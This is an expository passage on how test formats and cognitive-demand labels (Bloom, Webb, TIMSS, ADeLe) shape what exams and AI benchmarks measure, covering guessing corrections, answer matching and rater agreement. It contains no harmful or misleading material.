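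Answer options seem to affect reading tests more. In the eye-tracking study *Investigating cognitive processes in different item formats in reading tests* (2022), undergraduates read the passage more carefully and understood it more thoroughly when they had to write short answers, and relied more on test-taking strategies when they had options. In *Differential Effects of Question Formats in Math Assessment on Metacognition and Affect*, O'Neil and Brown (1997) found that open questions led 1,032 eighth-graders to use more cognitive strategies but to check their own work less.

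### Fact questions and case questions in medicine

Multiple-choice exams in medical schools include both bare factual questions and questions that describe a patient, so they are useful for testing whether content matters more than format. Hift, who favors multiple choice for final exams, gives an example that describes a patient. A 24-year-old woman has nosebleeds, swollen lymph nodes, a fungal infection of the mouth and a rash of small purple spots. Her platelet count is extremely low. The candidate must choose the most urgent treatment from antiretroviral therapy, fluconazole, imipenem, prednisone and a platelet infusion.

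The candidate has to infer that the patient probably has HIV and that her immune system is destroying her platelets, a condition called immune thrombocytopenic purpura. They must then rule out a severe bacterial infection and decide which problem to treat first. The intended answer is presumably prednisone, which suppresses the immune attack. An examiner could keep the same five options and ask which drug doctors usually give first for immune thrombocytopenic purpura. The format and answer would stay the same, but the candidate would no longer need to make most of these inferences.

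The case description makes reasoning necessary for many candidates, but not all, so Hift's claim that nobody could recognize the answer without working through the analysis is too strong. A student who has seen several similar cases may immediately connect purple spots and a low platelet count with prednisone, and a blind guess has a one-in-five chance of being right.

Hift reviews evidence that mostly supports the importance of content. Lambert Schuwirth and Cees van der Vleuten, two specialists in medical assessment, call questions with such descriptions context-rich and bare factual ones context-free. They report that scores on context-rich questions about the same material correlate almost perfectly across open and multiple-choice formats, while scores on different material in the same format correlate weakly. A student may simply know more about the heart than about the kidneys, so the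 weak correlations don't necessarily mean that each topic requires a different kind of thinking.

Edward Palmer and Peter Devitt compared multiple-choice items with modified essay questions, which present a case and ask for a series of short written answers. In one undergraduate exam, more than half the items in each format tested factual recall. In a later set of final exams, more than half of the multiple-choice items tested higher-level thinking, compared with a quarter of the essay items. These figures show how examiners classified the questions, not how students arrived at their answers, but they still count against the assumption that written answers ensure reasoning.

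Hift's explanation is one possibility: examiners who want different markers to grade written answers alike tend to break a question into small parts with rigid marking schemes, and each part is then more likely to ask for one fact. HLE's contributors faced a similar pressure because their answers also had to be short and undisputed.

### Guessing and elimination

Options also open a third route to a mark, in which the test-taker neither recalls the answer nor derives it. In the simplest case they guess. Suppose someone knows the answers to K of N five-option questions and guesses blindly at the rest. The expected numbers of right answers, R, and wrong answers, W, are

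R = K + (N − K)/5

W = 4(N − K)/5

Each wrong answer therefore stands for a quarter of a lucky one, and subtracting those lucky marks gives the standard correction for guessing:

K = R − W/4

On a five-option test, a test-taker with 68 right and 32 wrong out of 100 gets a corrected score of 68 − 32/4 = 60. Someone who knew 60 answers and guessed the other 40 would be expected to get the same result, with eight guesses correct. An examiner who deducts a quarter of a mark for each error applies the same correction. A blind guess then gains nothing on average, because 1/5 × 1 − 4/5 × 1/4 = 0.

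The correction matters most for low scores. About 12% of the 68 right answers above were lucky guesses. Someone who knew only 10 answers would get 28 right on average, and 18 of those, or 64%, would be lucky guesses.

Elimination is harder to correct for. Suppose a test-taker knows 40 answers and can rule out three of the five options on each of the other 60 questions. Guessing between the remaining two should give 30 more right answers, making 70 right and 30 wrong. The formula gives a corrected score of 62.5, although the test-taker could have written down only 40 answers without seeing the options.

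Ruling out options takes some knowledge and sometimes reasoning. A medical student might reject fluconazole because the patient's fungal infection is mild, without knowing what is wrong with her platelets. A teacher may want to reward that partial knowledge. Other eliminations use only clues in the wording, such as one option that is much longer than the rest. The correction for guessing treats both kinds of elimination the same, because it assumes that people either know an answer or guess blindly.

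Blind guessing succeeds less often when a question has more options. It also succeeds less often when any number of options can be correct, since five options then allow 32 possible combinations. Breuer and colleagues found a much larger gap between closed and open scores for true-false items than for items with four or five options, but no reliable further change when the number of options rose to between six and ten.

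### Taking the options away from language models

Evaluators of language models can test for these shortcuts by hiding the question. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer from the options alone. If a benchmark had no training set, they trained the model on half of its items and tested it on the other half.

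Without seeing the questions, the model scored 39% on MMLU, the four-option exam mentioned earlier, where chance would give 25%. It scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options, where chance would give 10%. GPT-4 Turbo, another language model, generated the extra wrong options in MMLU-Pro, and they may differ from the correct ones in ways a program can learn.

The guessing correction makes the comparison clearer. In general form it is

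(observed score − chance score) / (1 − chance score)

This gives about 19% for MMLU and 34% for MMLU-Pro. Going from four options to ten made a blind guess less likely to be right, but the options seem to contain more clues to the correct answer.

These scores measure how much information the options contain, not how much of it a model uses in an ordinary test. Without special training, Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro when shown only the options. A model that also sees the question may ignore this information.

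Evaluators can also remove the options and grade what the model writes. In Chandak and colleagues' version, called answer matching, the tested model is given only the question and writes its own answer. A second model is then given the question, the response and the reference answer, and judges whether the two answers mean the same thing. HLE's grader works in much the same way. Some evaluators instead keep the list but replace the correct option with "none of the others", so that a model can't simply recognize the correct answer.

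To test the method, the team compared several ways of grading Qwen2.5-7B on difficult problems from MATH, a mathematics benchmark whose answers a rule-based program can check. They used Scott's π to measure how well each way of grading agreed with the program, where 1 means the two always agree and 0 means they agree only as often as chance would predict. Answer matching scored 0.97 even with a very small grading model. Ordinary multiple choice scored 0.26, and in 85% of its errors the model received credit for a problem it got wrong when it had to write the answer.

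Averages can mislead here, as they did in the research on people. In one variant, the model judged each option separately and earned a mark only if it accepted the right one and rejected all the others. It scored about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching. But question-by-question agreement between the two methods was only 0.43, so they often gave marks for different problems.

For questions answered in words, the researchers graded 800 responses by hand for each of two benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond (a set of hard science questions). Recent models that graded with a reference answer agreed with the human graders about as well as the humans agreed with one another. Without the answer options, scores on GPQA-Diamond fell by more than 20%, and the best of the models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, reached 60%. Some models changed rank.

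The models' written responses resemble what Bennett, Berger and colleagues saw in people. When options were available, a model typically tried to solve the problem first. If its answer wasn't on the list, and so had to be wrong, it tried again or went through the options one at a time. These second attempts made multiple-choice responses longer, so answer matching cost no more overall, even with the extra grading step. For schools, written answers are far more expensive. Hift cites a study of American university entrance exams in which marking them cost 300 times as much as marking multiple choice.

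Answer matching largely prevents a model from answering by elimination, but it does not separate recall from reasoning, because a model can write a remembered date as easily as it can select one. Chandak and colleagues also did not test whether a model could fool the grader with a vague answer or with several answers at once.

Converting an old benchmark also changes what it covers. Many multiple-choice questions make sense only with their options, such as those that ask which of the following statements is true. The team kept only questions that were specific enough to stand alone and had a single correct answer. This removed more than half of the questions, and the rest leaned toward science and mathematics. A lower score on the converted benchmark could therefore reflect the new mix of subjects as well as the missing options, unless the evaluator compares scores on the same remaining questions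 in both formats.

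## How do examiners classify questions by the thinking they demand, and are the labels right?

Palmer and Devitt labeled each exam question by its cognitive demand, the kind and amount of thinking it requires, which let them report how many questions tested factual recall. Examiners have labeled questions this way since the 1950s, using a few published schemes. Someone reads a question, often before any student has tried it, and judges what a student must do to answer it.

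### Bloom's taxonomy and its revision

The best-known scheme is Bloom's taxonomy. Benjamin Bloom helped run examinations at the University of Chicago. According to Krathwohl's *A Revision of Bloom's Taxonomy*, he wanted universities to exchange test items that measured the same objective, so that each would spend less work on its annual exams. To do that, they needed a common vocabulary for objectives, which the taxonomy was meant to provide.

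*Taxonomy of Educational Objectives* (1956), by Bloom, Engelhart and colleagues, divides learning objectives into six categories: knowledge, comprehension, application, analysis, synthesis and evaluation. For the ideal gas law, stating PV = nRT would be knowledge, putting it into words would be comprehension, and using it to find a pressure would be application. Working out which assumption fails when a real gas departs from the law would be analysis. Designing an experiment to detect the failure would be synthesis, and judging two such experiments against stated criteria would be evaluation.

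In *Probing Internal Assumptions of the Revised Bloom’s Taxonomy*, Larsen, Endo and Yee (2022) summarize the studies that undermined the idea that the categories form a cumulative hierarchy, with each level building on the one below. A single underlying factor predicted students' performance in all six categories, some nonadjacent categories were directly connected, and synthesis seemed to be more complex than evaluation. Teachers and researchers also had trouble telling the categories apart.

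Lorin Anderson, David Krathwohl and colleagues published a revision of Bloom's taxonomy in 2001. They renamed the categories remember, understand, apply, analyze, evaluate and create, with create at the top. They also added a second dimension to separate the kind of knowledge a question involves from what the student does with it. Knowledge can be factual, conceptual, procedural or metacognitive (knowledge about one's own thinking). The six categories and four kinds of knowledge form a grid of 24 cells, and an examiner places each question in one of them. For example, listing the steps of a laboratory procedure means remembering procedural knowledge, while carrying out the steps means applying it.

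The top two levels of the taxonomy, evaluate and create, fit closed answers badly. Larsen and colleagues interpret evaluate questions as having no definitive right answer, only arguments with more or less support, and create questions as asking for something new. But they note that nobody had directly tested whether a question's format limits the level it can reach.

### Webb's levels and the TIMSS domains

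Norman Webb, of the Wisconsin Center for Education Research, developed a scheme for checking whether a state's tests demand as much thinking as its curriculum. Webb (2002), in *Depth-of-Knowledge Levels for Four Content Areas*, describes four levels:

- Level 1, recall: remembering a fact, definition or term, or following a well-known procedure.
- Level 2, skills and concepts: making some decisions about how to approach the problem, such as how to group data before comparing them.
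- Level 3, strategic thinking: reasoning, planning and using evidence, usually on a problem that isn't routine.
- Level 4, extended thinking: connecting several ideas and choosing among many approaches, usually over a long period.

For science questions, Webb adds a test for Level 1, where a student "either knows the answer or does not". A question is at Level 1 if the knowledge it requires automatically provides the answer. Otherwise it is at Level 2 or above.

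Spending longer on a task doesn't raise its level. Webb rates taking a river's temperature every day for a month and graphing the results as Level 2, and conducting a study of the river with several variables as Level 4. Many timed tests contain no Level 4 questions, so raters usually choose among the lower three levels.

TIMSS, an international study of fourth- and eighth-grade achievement in mathematics and science, sorts its questions into three domains. Knowing covers facts, concepts and routine procedures. Applying means using that knowledge to solve familiar kinds of problems. Reasoning covers unfamiliar situations, complex contexts and multi-step problems, and includes drawing a valid conclusion from given information.

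"Reasoning" can mean different things in different schemes. Wang and Schueler (2026) note in *The Challenge of Capturing Higher-Order Thinking Skills at Scale* that 20% to 25% of TIMSS items belong to the reasoning domain, but that outside researchers Kun Yuan and Vi-Nhuan Le counted only 2% of the test's items as higher-order. Even if all of those higher-order items were in the reasoning domain, they would make up no more than a tenth of it.

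### Four questions under each scheme

The table shows one reasonable way to label four questions, three of them from earlier sections. Each label is for a student who knows the basics of the subject but hasn't seen the question before.

| Question | Bloom (1956) | Revised Bloom | Webb | TIMSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many paired tendons does the small bone in a hummingbird's tail support? | Knowledge | Remember, factual | Level 1 | Knowing |
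| What is the pressure of two moles of an ideal gas in 49.2 litres at 300 kelvin? | Application | Apply, procedural | Level 1 | Applying |
| Ana is taller than Ben, and Ben is taller than Cal. Who is the shortest? | Comprehension | Understand, conceptual | Level 2 | Reasoning |
| On which class of graphs does the two-token process make every placement equally likely? | Analysis | Analyze, conceptual | Level 3 | Reasoning |

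All four schemes put the tendon question at the bottom and the graph question at or near the top of what a closed-answer test usually reaches. They differ on the order of the two in between. Both versions of Bloom's taxonomy rank the gas problem above the height puzzle, because they place using a formula at a higher level than drawing a simple conclusion. Webb's scheme and TIMSS reverse that order.

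Webb's own rules also conflict on the gas problem. Webb assigns simple word problems that a student can solve with a formula to Level 1. But knowing the gas law doesn't automatically provide the answer of 1.00 atmosphere, so the "knows the answer or does not" test points to Level 2. In *A Guide for Using Webb's Depth of Knowledge*, Hess (2013) says it is appropriate for a rater torn between two levels to assign the higher one. That would put the gas problem at Level 2, but it would also make a test with many doubtful cases look more demanding.

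A strict rater could give the graph question Level 2. Webb usually assigns Level 3 to questions that require students to explain their thinking, and this one asks only for a letter.

These choices change how much of a test seems to measure reasoning. If everything above the bottom category counts as reasoning, three of the four questions qualify under Bloom's taxonomy and two under Webb's scheme. If only Webb's Level 3 and above counts, one does. A higher Bloom category also doesn't always mean a higher Webb level. Hess combines the two schemes in a grid and places some analysis, such as identifying a pattern, and even some creation, such as brainstorming ideas, at Webb's Level 1.

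### Demand and difficulty

A question's difficulty is how many test-takers get it wrong, which is separate from how much thinking it demands. Most people would miss the tendon question because they have never learned the fact, even though it demands very little thinking. The height puzzle demands an inference, but almost every adult would get it right. Hess tells raters to judge the complexity of the thinking and to ignore whether a task is hard.

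HLE's filter, which kept questions that leading models failed, therefore selected for difficulty and not for demand.

Exam results also show that a question's category can be a poor guide to its difficulty. In *Assessment of factual recall and higher-order cognitive domains* (2021), raters used Bloom's categories to label the questions in a closed-book medical exam. Students averaged 73.0% on 82 remember questions, 70.1% on 42 understand questions and 73.8% on four apply questions. Four questions are too few to judge the apply category, but the remember and understand averages are close, and scores varied far more within each category than between categories.

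Demand and difficulty can still be related on a particular test. On the Massachusetts English exams that Wang and Schueler studied, higher-order questions tended to be slightly harder. They were nearly always much harder in third grade, but in tenth grade they were sometimes about as hard as other questions. Using difficulty as a stand-in for demand would therefore give different results in different grades.

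### Why lists of verbs mislabel questions

Teachers' guides often list verbs for each level, such as "identify" for recall and "judge" for evaluation, and some researchers have built programs that label questions by their verbs alone. But the same verb can introduce tasks that demand different kinds of thinking. Most adults can answer "calculate 7 × 8" from memory, while "calculate how many ways dominoes can cover a 2 × 10 board" may require the solver to invent a method.

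The lists reflect this overlap. *Understanding Depth of Knowledge and Cognitive Complexity*, a guide that discusses Wisconsin's state exam, lists "calculate" at three of Webb's four levels for science. It warns that verbs alone don't determine the level. Hess gives the same warning and tells raters to look at what comes after the verb.

Larsen and colleagues tested how much these words reveal. They labeled 940 biology questions by hand and recorded the prompt word, such as "which" or "describe", in the 771 that had a clear one. More than half of the questions used a question word rather than an action verb, so a list of verbs would have nothing to match. To measure how evenly each word was spread over the levels, the researchers borrowed an index from ecology, where it describes how evenly animals are divided among species:

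J′ = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ / ln S

Here pᵢ is the share of a word's uses that fall at level i, and S is the number of levels at which the word appears. A value near 0 means nearly all uses fall at one level, and 1 means an even spread. "Describe" scored 0.66, with 30 of its 59 uses at the remember level, 20 at understand and nine across the other four levels.

The index exaggerates the case against verbs. "Name" scored 1.00, the maximum, because its 27 uses were split almost evenly between remember and understand. But it never appeared at a higher level, so it is still of some use to a rater. Dividing by the logarithm of six, the total number of levels, would reduce its score to 0.39.

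A simpler calculation from the same data supports the researchers' conclusion. The five most common prompt words, "which", "what", "describe", "how" and "explain", account for 504 questions. Guessing the most frequent level for each word would label 240 of them (48%) correctly. Knowing the prompt word barely helps, since answering "understand" every time would still get 230 (46%) right.

### How well raters agree

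If a question's verb isn't enough to classify it, someone has to read the whole question and judge. Two raters who labeled questions at random would sometimes agree, so researchers usually report Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance in the same way as the correction for guessing. Like Scott's π, it is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. In *The retention benefits of cumulative versus non-cumulative midterms in introductory biology* (2021), two raters sorted exam questions into lower-order and higher-order and agreed on 86% of them. Their kappa was 0.71, which implies that they would have agreed on about 52% by chance.

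Other teams report similar figures. Two judges in *Distractor Efficiency in an Item Pool for a Statistics Classroom Exam* (2018), who relied partly on verbs, reached 0.67 on 164 questions. Larsen and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters, and reported 0.70 for the cognitive process and 0.68 for the kind of knowledge on the 159 biology questions that all three of their coders labeled. The raters of the closed-book medical exam reached 0.78 on weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones.

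Raw agreement percentages can overstate reliability because raters sometimes agree by chance. Wang and Schueler report 95.5% agreement on whether a Massachusetts question was higher-order, but only 19% of the questions were. Two raters who each labeled a random 19% of the questions as higher-order would agree on about 69% of all questions (0.19² + 0.81²). On that assumption, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would still be high, at about 0.85.

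Raters agree more after discussing examples and writing down rules. In *The process of developing a rubric to assess the cognitive complexity* (2020), three staff members rated multiple-choice questions that medical students had written. Over three rounds of rating and discussion, their intraclass correlation, a measure of consistency for ratings on a scale, rose from 0.63 to 0.94.

Some of these rules are conventions that another team could reasonably reject. The raters in the biology midterm study classed an "apply" question as higher-order only if it took two or more cognitive steps. They didn't count finding the relevant facts in a long word problem as a step, nor did they count a second step that a student could replace with a memorized algorithm. Such rules make labels consistent, but raters who follow them can agree and still be wrong about what students do.

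### Do the labels mark separate skills?

If the categories describe real differences in thinking, those differences should show up in the questions people write and the answers students give. Larsen and colleagues looked for them in 940 questions, of which 834 came from 12 biology courses at one American university and the rest were sample questions from two national exams. Users of the revised taxonomy often treat its two dimensions as independent, meaning that a rater can't predict the process a question requires from the kind of knowledge in it.

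The two dimensions were related. Factual knowledge accounted for 38% of the questions and remembering for 44%. If the two were independent, about 17% of questions would involve both, but 28% did. Procedural knowledge was mostly paired with applying, and conceptual knowledge with the other four processes. No question required metacognitive knowledge.

The cause may lie in the subject or in the habits of the people who write its exams. Larsen and colleagues point out that recall questions may be easier to write, as the cost argument about HLE also suggests. They recommend labeling both dimensions anyway, because a single label would get the rare combinations wrong.

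Wang and Schueler, with a research assistant, labeled 3,570 questions from the English exams that Massachusetts gave between 2001 and 2023, treating Webb's Levels 3 and 4 as higher-order. They then fitted statistical models to students' answers in 133 sets of results, each from one grade, year and version of the exam. The simplest model explained the answers with a single factor, an unobserved ability in English. Another had one factor for higher-order questions and one for the rest, and estimated the correlation between the two factors.

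If many students were good at one kind of thinking and poor at the other, that correlation would be well below 1. For exams from 2017 onward, it averaged 0.97 and never fell below 0.92. For exams up to 2014, it averaged 0.86 and fell as low as 0.66. The single-factor model fitted all 133 sets of results well, while the two-factor model produced a usable solution for only 100.

Wang and Schueler's main explanation is that Massachusetts designed the exams to measure one ability. Test developers commonly drop trial questions if students' scores on them don't rise and fall with their total scores, which can remove evidence of a second skill before the real exam. Higher-order questions were also scarce, never making up half of an exam. But scarcity can't explain the whole result, because the two factors became harder to tell apart even as the share of higher-order questions rose from 17% in the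 older exams to 28% in the newer ones.

The higher-order score added a little information beyond the lower-order score. Among tenth-graders, a higher-order score one standard deviation above average was associated with a college enrollment rate 1.26 percentage points higher at the student's school, after controlling for the lower-order score. For the lower-order score, the difference was 5.36 points. This evidence is modest because the researchers had enrollment rates only for schools, not records for individual students. They advise against the method for most exams and urge anyone who uses it to check first that the two scores can be separated.

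As with answer formats, a high correlation doesn't prove that students think the same way on both kinds of question, since the same schooling and practice may raise scores on both. Many students may also have used a different kind of thinking from the one the label names.

### Asking test-takers

One way to check the labels is to ask students to classify the same questions. Stringer, Santen and colleagues (2021), in *Examining Bloom’s Taxonomy in Multiple Choice Questions*, gave 137 first-year medical students 20 practice questions on hormones and the glands that produce them. A group of clinicians and educators had already agreed that ten were lower-order and ten higher-order. After each answer, students said which kind they thought the question was and how confident they were.

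The students matched the faculty's label 70.2% of the time. The faculty had labeled half the questions higher-order and half lower-order, so random labels would have matched half the time, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.40. The faculty had labeled question 8 higher-order, but 81% of students called it lower-order, and only 1.5% answered it incorrectly. Stringer and colleagues think most students recognized a familiar pattern.

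Students who answered a question incorrectly had about three times the odds of calling it higher-order as students who answered correctly. Less confident students also chose that label more often. But students with lower total scores did not label more questions higher-order, so the label seemed to depend on whether a student knew the answer to the particular question. Some students may also have confused the thinking a question demands with its difficulty, since a question can feel complex because they can't recall the answer.

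A student's label is a brief judgment made afterwards. Test researchers get more direct evidence of how students reach their answers from think-aloud interviews, in which students say what they are thinking while they solve a problem. The interviewer works with one student at a time and usually starts with a practice task. Ercikan, in *New Directions in Assessing Historical Thinking*, describes a history assessment in which the administrator asked each student to "tell me what you are thinking as you read the questions".

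Researchers use the term "cognitive lab" in different ways. Leighton and Lehman, in *Think-aloud Interviews and Cognitive Labs*, reserve it for interviews about how people understand a question, and use think-aloud interviews to study how they solve it. Arieli-Attali, Katz and Cayton-Hodges (2023), in *The Many Faces of Cognitive Labs in Educational Measurement*, apply it to a family of methods that includes both. They argue that only uninterrupted thinking aloud can trace authentic thought processes, and only to some extent.

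The NAGB slide suggests asking test-takers what they are doing and why. Arieli-Attali and colleagues warn that such questions may divert a student's thinking if asked during a task. If they are asked afterward, the student may give an interpretation of what happened instead of a record of it. The history instructions also asked students to put each question into their own words, which some might not have done otherwise.

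The researchers then transcribe the recordings, code what each student said and check whether independent coders agree. For the gas problem, "I've seen this one, it's one atmosphere" would count as recall, and "PV equals nRT, so I divide by the volume" as applying a formula. A student who said "two moles fill about 45 litres at freezing point, and this is a bit warmer and a bit bigger, so about one" would be making an inference. The researchers can then compare the codes with the level the question writer intended.

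Ketterlin-Geller, Haider and McMurrer (2024), in *Using Evidence from Task-Based Interviews for Development and Validation of Classroom Assessments*, used two kinds of interview while developing a mathematics assessment for children from kindergarten to second grade. They held 64 interviews with 32 children to learn how children understood the concepts, then 106 think-aloud interviews with 14 children to see whether draft questions drew out that understanding.

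They also warn that talking while solving a problem takes up working memory, which may change how a student does a hard task. On an easy task, the thinking may be so automatic that the student has nothing to report. Researchers therefore recommend tasks of moderate difficulty. These weaknesses seriously limit the method's use for separating recall from reasoning, because fast recall is the process students are least able to describe. Someone who says "I just knew it" may have remembered the answer or worked it out too quickly to notice. A similar doubt applies to the working that language models write before they answer.

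Interviews are also slow and expensive, so samples are small, and a coder who knows the intended level may hear what they expect. These drawbacks help explain why test-makers so seldom conduct them. Ketterlin-Geller and colleagues cite a survey of 283 published test reviews in which only 1.8%, about five, reported any evidence about response processes.

### Thirty students and a mathematics test

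The writers of a large-scale mathematics test used Bloom's 1956 taxonomy to decide what kind of thinking each item should require. Gierl (1997), in *Comparing Cognitive Representations of Test Developers and Students on a Mathematics Test*, examined whether the taxonomy helped them anticipate what students would actually do.

Thirty Grade 7 students thought aloud as they solved items from the test. Gierl classified their responses with a coding system based on the same taxonomy, then compared each student's process with the one the item writers had expected. The two matched about 54% of the time. Gierl concluded that the taxonomy did not give item writers an accurate model of students' thinking.

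Whether 54% is a poor match rate depends on the number of levels. If the items and the students' processes were spread evenly over three levels, chance would produce a match a third of the time, so 54% would be a clear but modest improvement. With two levels, chance would produce a match half the time, and the labels would be almost useless. The study covered thirty students in one grade taking one test, so it can't establish a general error rate. Some of the mismatches may also have come from the coding or from the effort of talking.

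Still, agreement among raters doesn't show whether their labels match students' thinking. Trained raters often agree with one another on more than 85% of questions, but the item writers in Gierl's study correctly predicted students' thinking only slightly more than half the time.

### A label is a hypothesis about test-takers

Such mismatches are easier to understand if we read a label as a prediction about particular people. *Assessment of higher order cognitive skills in undergraduate education* (Palmer and Devitt, 2007) prints two medical questions with the raters' reasons for their labels. The harder-looking one describes a 68-year-old man who is having his third gallbladder attack in two years and had a heart attack a month ago. The student must choose among immediate surgery, delayed surgery and other treatments. The raters put this question at the highest of their three levels because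 it calls for judgment.

The label is probably right for a student who has to weigh the risk of surgery so soon after a heart attack against the risk of another gallbladder attack. A surgeon who has handled many such patients may know at once what to do, and so answer the same question correctly largely by recall.

Raters can also label a question as recall when it can be answered by reasoning. The other question asks for the most likely cause of acute pancreatitis in an obese 16-year-old girl, and the raters called it a test of "knowledge recall only". But a student who has forgotten the usual causes could still infer the answer from knowing that obesity makes gallstones more likely and that a gallstone can block the duct from the pancreas.

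The right label for a question can depend on what students have been taught. Larsen and colleagues give the example of an instructor who hands out a study guide with the accepted analyses of a graph. A question about the graph then requires students to remember, although it is still worded as an analysis question. The coders did not know what each class had covered, so they judged every question from its text alone, as most raters do.

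Test designers can make these predictions easier to check. They can say in each label who the intended test-taker is, such as "two or more steps for someone who knows the gas law but has not practiced this type of problem". They can also list every fact and step a question requires instead of giving the whole question one category, an approach Larsen and colleagues propose for future research. Designers can then ask a small group of intended test-takers to think aloud as they answer, to see which steps they take and which they skip.

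## What do AI benchmarks demand when their questions are rated one by one?

Webb's levels and Bloom's original categories put each question on a single scale, so a rater can't record that a question needs rare knowledge but little reasoning, or the reverse. An alternative is to rate each question separately for every kind of knowledge or thinking it might require. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rate 16,108 questions from AI benchmarks this way. They call the rated collection ADeLe, short for annotated demand levels. *Nature* published a revised version of the paper in 2026.

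### Eighteen ratings for each question

The questions come from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. The team chose benchmarks on which models about as capable as GPT-4 scored below 75%. They left out tasks that require long answers or have several valid ones, and accepted multiple-choice questions only if they had at least four options. ADeLe therefore describes what closed-answer tests demand, but can't show whether open-ended tests would demand more reasoning.

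Zhou and colleagues wrote 18 rubrics, one for each demand. Each rubric defines six levels, from 0 (no demand) to 5+ (very high), and gives three example questions for each level. GPT-4o received one rubric and one question at a time, wrote out its reasoning, and then gave a whole-number rating. This produced 18 ratings for each of 16,108 questions, or 289,944 in total.

Eleven scales cover general abilities. They include logical reasoning, which means applying rules or procedures to premises, and quantitative reasoning, which means working with numbers. Others cover understanding text, forming abstractions, picking out relevant information and modeling other people's minds. Five scales cover knowledge, with one each for the natural, social, applied and formal sciences and one for everyday knowledge. Medicine and law count as applied sciences, and mathematics as a formal science.

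The last two scales measure things that make a question harder without requiring deeper thought. Atypicality is how unlikely the question is to have appeared in books, tests or websites. Volume is based on how long a competent person would need to finish the question. A nineteenth number, unguessability, is the chance that a guess fails, which is 75% for an ordinary four-option question.

The table shows half of the ratings for three questions. One is about a population, one is about a Baron Todd, and one describes a 58-year-old male patient.

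| Scale | Population | Baron Todd | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Applied sciences | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Natural sciences | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Formal sciences | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Social sciences | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyday knowledge | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Atypicality | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Volume | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The patient question requires the highest level of medical knowledge and a moderate amount of logic. A single label such as "reasoning question" would hide the medical knowledge it requires. The full set of ratings works like a graded Q-matrix, a table used in some statistical models of testing to list the skills each question requires.

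### From ratings to abilities

To measure a model's ability on a scale, Zhou and colleagues plot how often it succeeds at each demand level and fit a falling S-shaped curve:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(k(d − a)))

Here d is the demand level, k is how steeply the success rate falls as demand rises, and a is the model's ability, the level at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a = 3.5 and k = 2 answers about 95% of level 2 questions correctly, 73% at level 3, 27% at level 4 and 5% at level 5. It misses more than a quarter of the level 3 questions even though they are below its ability level.

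An ability depends less on the mix of questions than a percentage score does. Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, had an ability of 4.3 in natural-science knowledge and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. If an evaluator added 500 copies of every level 5 question, its percentage score would fall below 40%, but its success rate at each level would stay the same, and so would its ability.

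Most questions make several demands at once, so a wrong answer could have several causes. The team therefore counts a question toward a scale only if no other scale has a higher rating. The patient question counts only toward applied-science knowledge, at level 5, so a model that lacks the medical fact doesn't lose credit for logic.

This rule doesn't help when ratings are tied. A mathematics problem rated 4 for both formal knowledge and logical reasoning counts toward both curves, so failing it lowers both ability estimates, whichever ability caused the failure.

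Ability scores above 5 also call for caution, because the ratings stop at 5+. To fit the curves, the team assumed that success falls to zero at level 20 and gave that point half of the total weight. An ability of 6 or 7 is therefore largely an extrapolation. The team also calculates ability as the area under the curve, which matches the half-success level only if the curve starts near 100%. For a weak model with a half-success level of a = 1 and a slope of k = 0.5, success starts at 62% and the area is 1.95, nearly twice the half-success level.

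### Reasoning tests that demand knowledge

In the supplement to the *Nature* version, Zhou and colleagues applied the rubrics to more benchmarks cited as evidence about reasoning. GPQA, the hard science questions mentioned earlier, is a clear mismatch for that purpose. Its highest ratings are for knowledge, while its reasoning ratings center on level 3. GPQA-Diamond, its harder subset, has a larger share of questions with high knowledge ratings but a somewhat smaller share at level 4 for reasoning. GPQA's creators set out to write expert questions that resist a web search, so the mismatch lies mainly in how others use the scores, and the supplement gives the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example.

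SuperGPQA, which covers hundreds of graduate disciplines, has a similar profile. Its questions mostly need mid-level reasoning about specialized facts. The main collection also includes questions from China's civil service exam. Their publishers present them as a test of logical reasoning, but they also make considerable demands on most of the other scales.

Other benchmarks demand little specialist knowledge and not much reasoning. GSM8K's grade-school word problems are rated at the low end of the reasoning scales. Most ratings for SVAMP, another set of elementary word problems, are around level 1. MATH500, a widely used set of competition problems, is mostly at levels 2 and 3.

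These differences help explain why researchers reach opposite conclusions about whether models can reason. A 14-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek scored close to the maximum on GSM8K. On OlymMATH, a set of olympiad-style problems, it scored 61.8% on the easy half and 13.3% on the hard half. Ratings for logical and quantitative reasoning center on level 3 in the easy half and shift toward level 4 in the hard half. On a steep curve like the one above, a one-level difference is enough to produce a drop that large.

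A test can also become harder because its questions get longer. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee and colleagues gave models puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between pegs, and found that success collapsed as the puzzles grew. Zhou and colleagues attribute the collapse mainly to the number of moves required. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 1,023 for ten discs. A model that made each move correctly 99.9% of the time would finish without an error in about 36% of attempts (0.999¹⁰²³), even if no single move was difficult.

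Whether this rules out poor reasoning depends on how reasoning is defined. If it includes keeping track of a changing situation, as it does for Wang and colleagues, then staying accurate over a thousand moves is partly a reasoning skill. Zhou and colleagues' scales instead count much of that skill under volume.

### Model size and reasoning training

The 15 tested models came from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek, and all date from early 2025 or before. Six were reasoning models, which developers train to write long intermediate steps before answering. Zhou and colleagues found that knowledge abilities depended mostly on model size, and were high in very large models and lower in small ones, including small models trained on the output of larger ones. Reasoning models had clearly higher logical and quantitative abilities, and were better at picking out relevant information. They also did better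 on questions about other people's minds, though there were only about 300 such questions.

Reasoning training could make up for a large difference in size. Overall, Llama-3.1-405B answered 68.3% of questions correctly, while DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, about one twenty-ninth the size, answered 69.8%. Within each model family, the largest model was little better than the second-largest on nearly every scale.

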